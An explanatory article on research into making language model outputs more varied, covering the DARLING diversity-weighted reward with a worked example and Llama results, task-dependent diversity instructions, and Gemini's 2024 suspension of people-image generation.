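Suppose a model writes four descriptions of a wedding. Two feature a white dress and score 0.9 for quality, one features a red sari and scores 0.8, and one features a Yoruba headwrap and scores 0.7. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. If the reward is quality alone, the average is 0.825, so only the white-dress descriptions become more likely. In this example, DARLING multiplies each quality score by the share of the other answers that the description differs from. Each white-dress description differs from two of the other three, so its reward falls to 0.9 × 2/3, or 0.6. The sari and headwrap descriptions differ from all the others, so their rewards stay at 0.8 and 0.7. The average is now 0.675, so the sari and headwrap descriptions become more likely and the white-dress descriptions become less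 likely.

Li and colleagues trained two of Meta's Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real users. An AI judge produced the writing ratings:

| Model | Training | Distinct answers per prompt | Creative writing rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Before | 5.28 | 636 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Quality only | 2.08 | 659 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DARLING | 5.49 | 905 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Before | 2.95 | 737 |
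| Llama 3.3 70B | Quality only | 2.31 | 1261 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | DARLING | 4.26 | 1531 |

The added variety did not lower quality, as rated by the AI judge. But the tests did not measure cultural content, and an example in the paper suggests that answers can become more varied and still be Western. Before training, the larger model named Amazon all four times it was asked for a shop selling leather wallets. Afterwards it suggested two American brands, Fossil and Coach, once each, and an Australian one, Bellroy, twice.

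DARLING also can't reward an answer that the model never writes. If all eight weddings have white dresses, none counts as different from the others, so every reward is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. The classifier might also treat a white dress and a sari as details of the same wedding, and so not count the two answers as different.

### Varying only what should vary

Some answers should not vary. Jain and colleagues divide requests into eight types, including questions with one correct answer, problems with several possible solutions, encyclopedia-style questions, creative writing and advice. They have the model identify the type, then tell it what to vary. For a maths problem, the model varies the approach but keeps the answer, while for a story it varies things like genre, theme and point of view.

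The test used 344 prompts and five models, with five responses collected for each prompt. When a question had one correct answer, general instructions to be diverse produced about two different answers on average. With task-dependent instructions, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet consistently gave one answer. On open-ended tasks, the task-dependent instructions produced more variety than the general ones, with little loss of quality as measured by checklists written for each prompt.

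AI judges measured variety using the same definitions as the instructions, so the evaluation was partly circular. The method also depends on recognising the type of request, which the commercial models did correctly about 85% of the time and the two smaller, downloadable models about half the time. In an early experiment, Jain and colleagues replaced DARLING's classifier with their definitions. This increased variety further on open-ended tasks and reduced it where answers should agree.

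The instructions for stories don't mention culture, so five stories could differ in genre and theme but all take place in American suburbs. A developer could add setting and customs to those instructions, but would then have to decide when a user has already chosen them.

In February 2024, Google suspended Gemini's generation of pictures of people after requests for Nazi soldiers produced racially diverse ones. Kiden and colleagues attribute the pictures to an effort to enforce diversity regardless of what the user intended. Varying ethnicity is reasonable for a prompt like "a family", which leaves it open, but misrepresents history when the prompt largely settles it, as "a German soldier in 1943" does.

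Sorting requests by type might not prevent this mistake, because a request for a picture looks like creative work even when some details must be historically accurate. The system would have to judge each detail separately, keeping the army and the year but varying the weather or the pose. Varying people's ethnicity also doesn't change other defaults. Gemini was still drawing Western breakfasts a year after the suspension.
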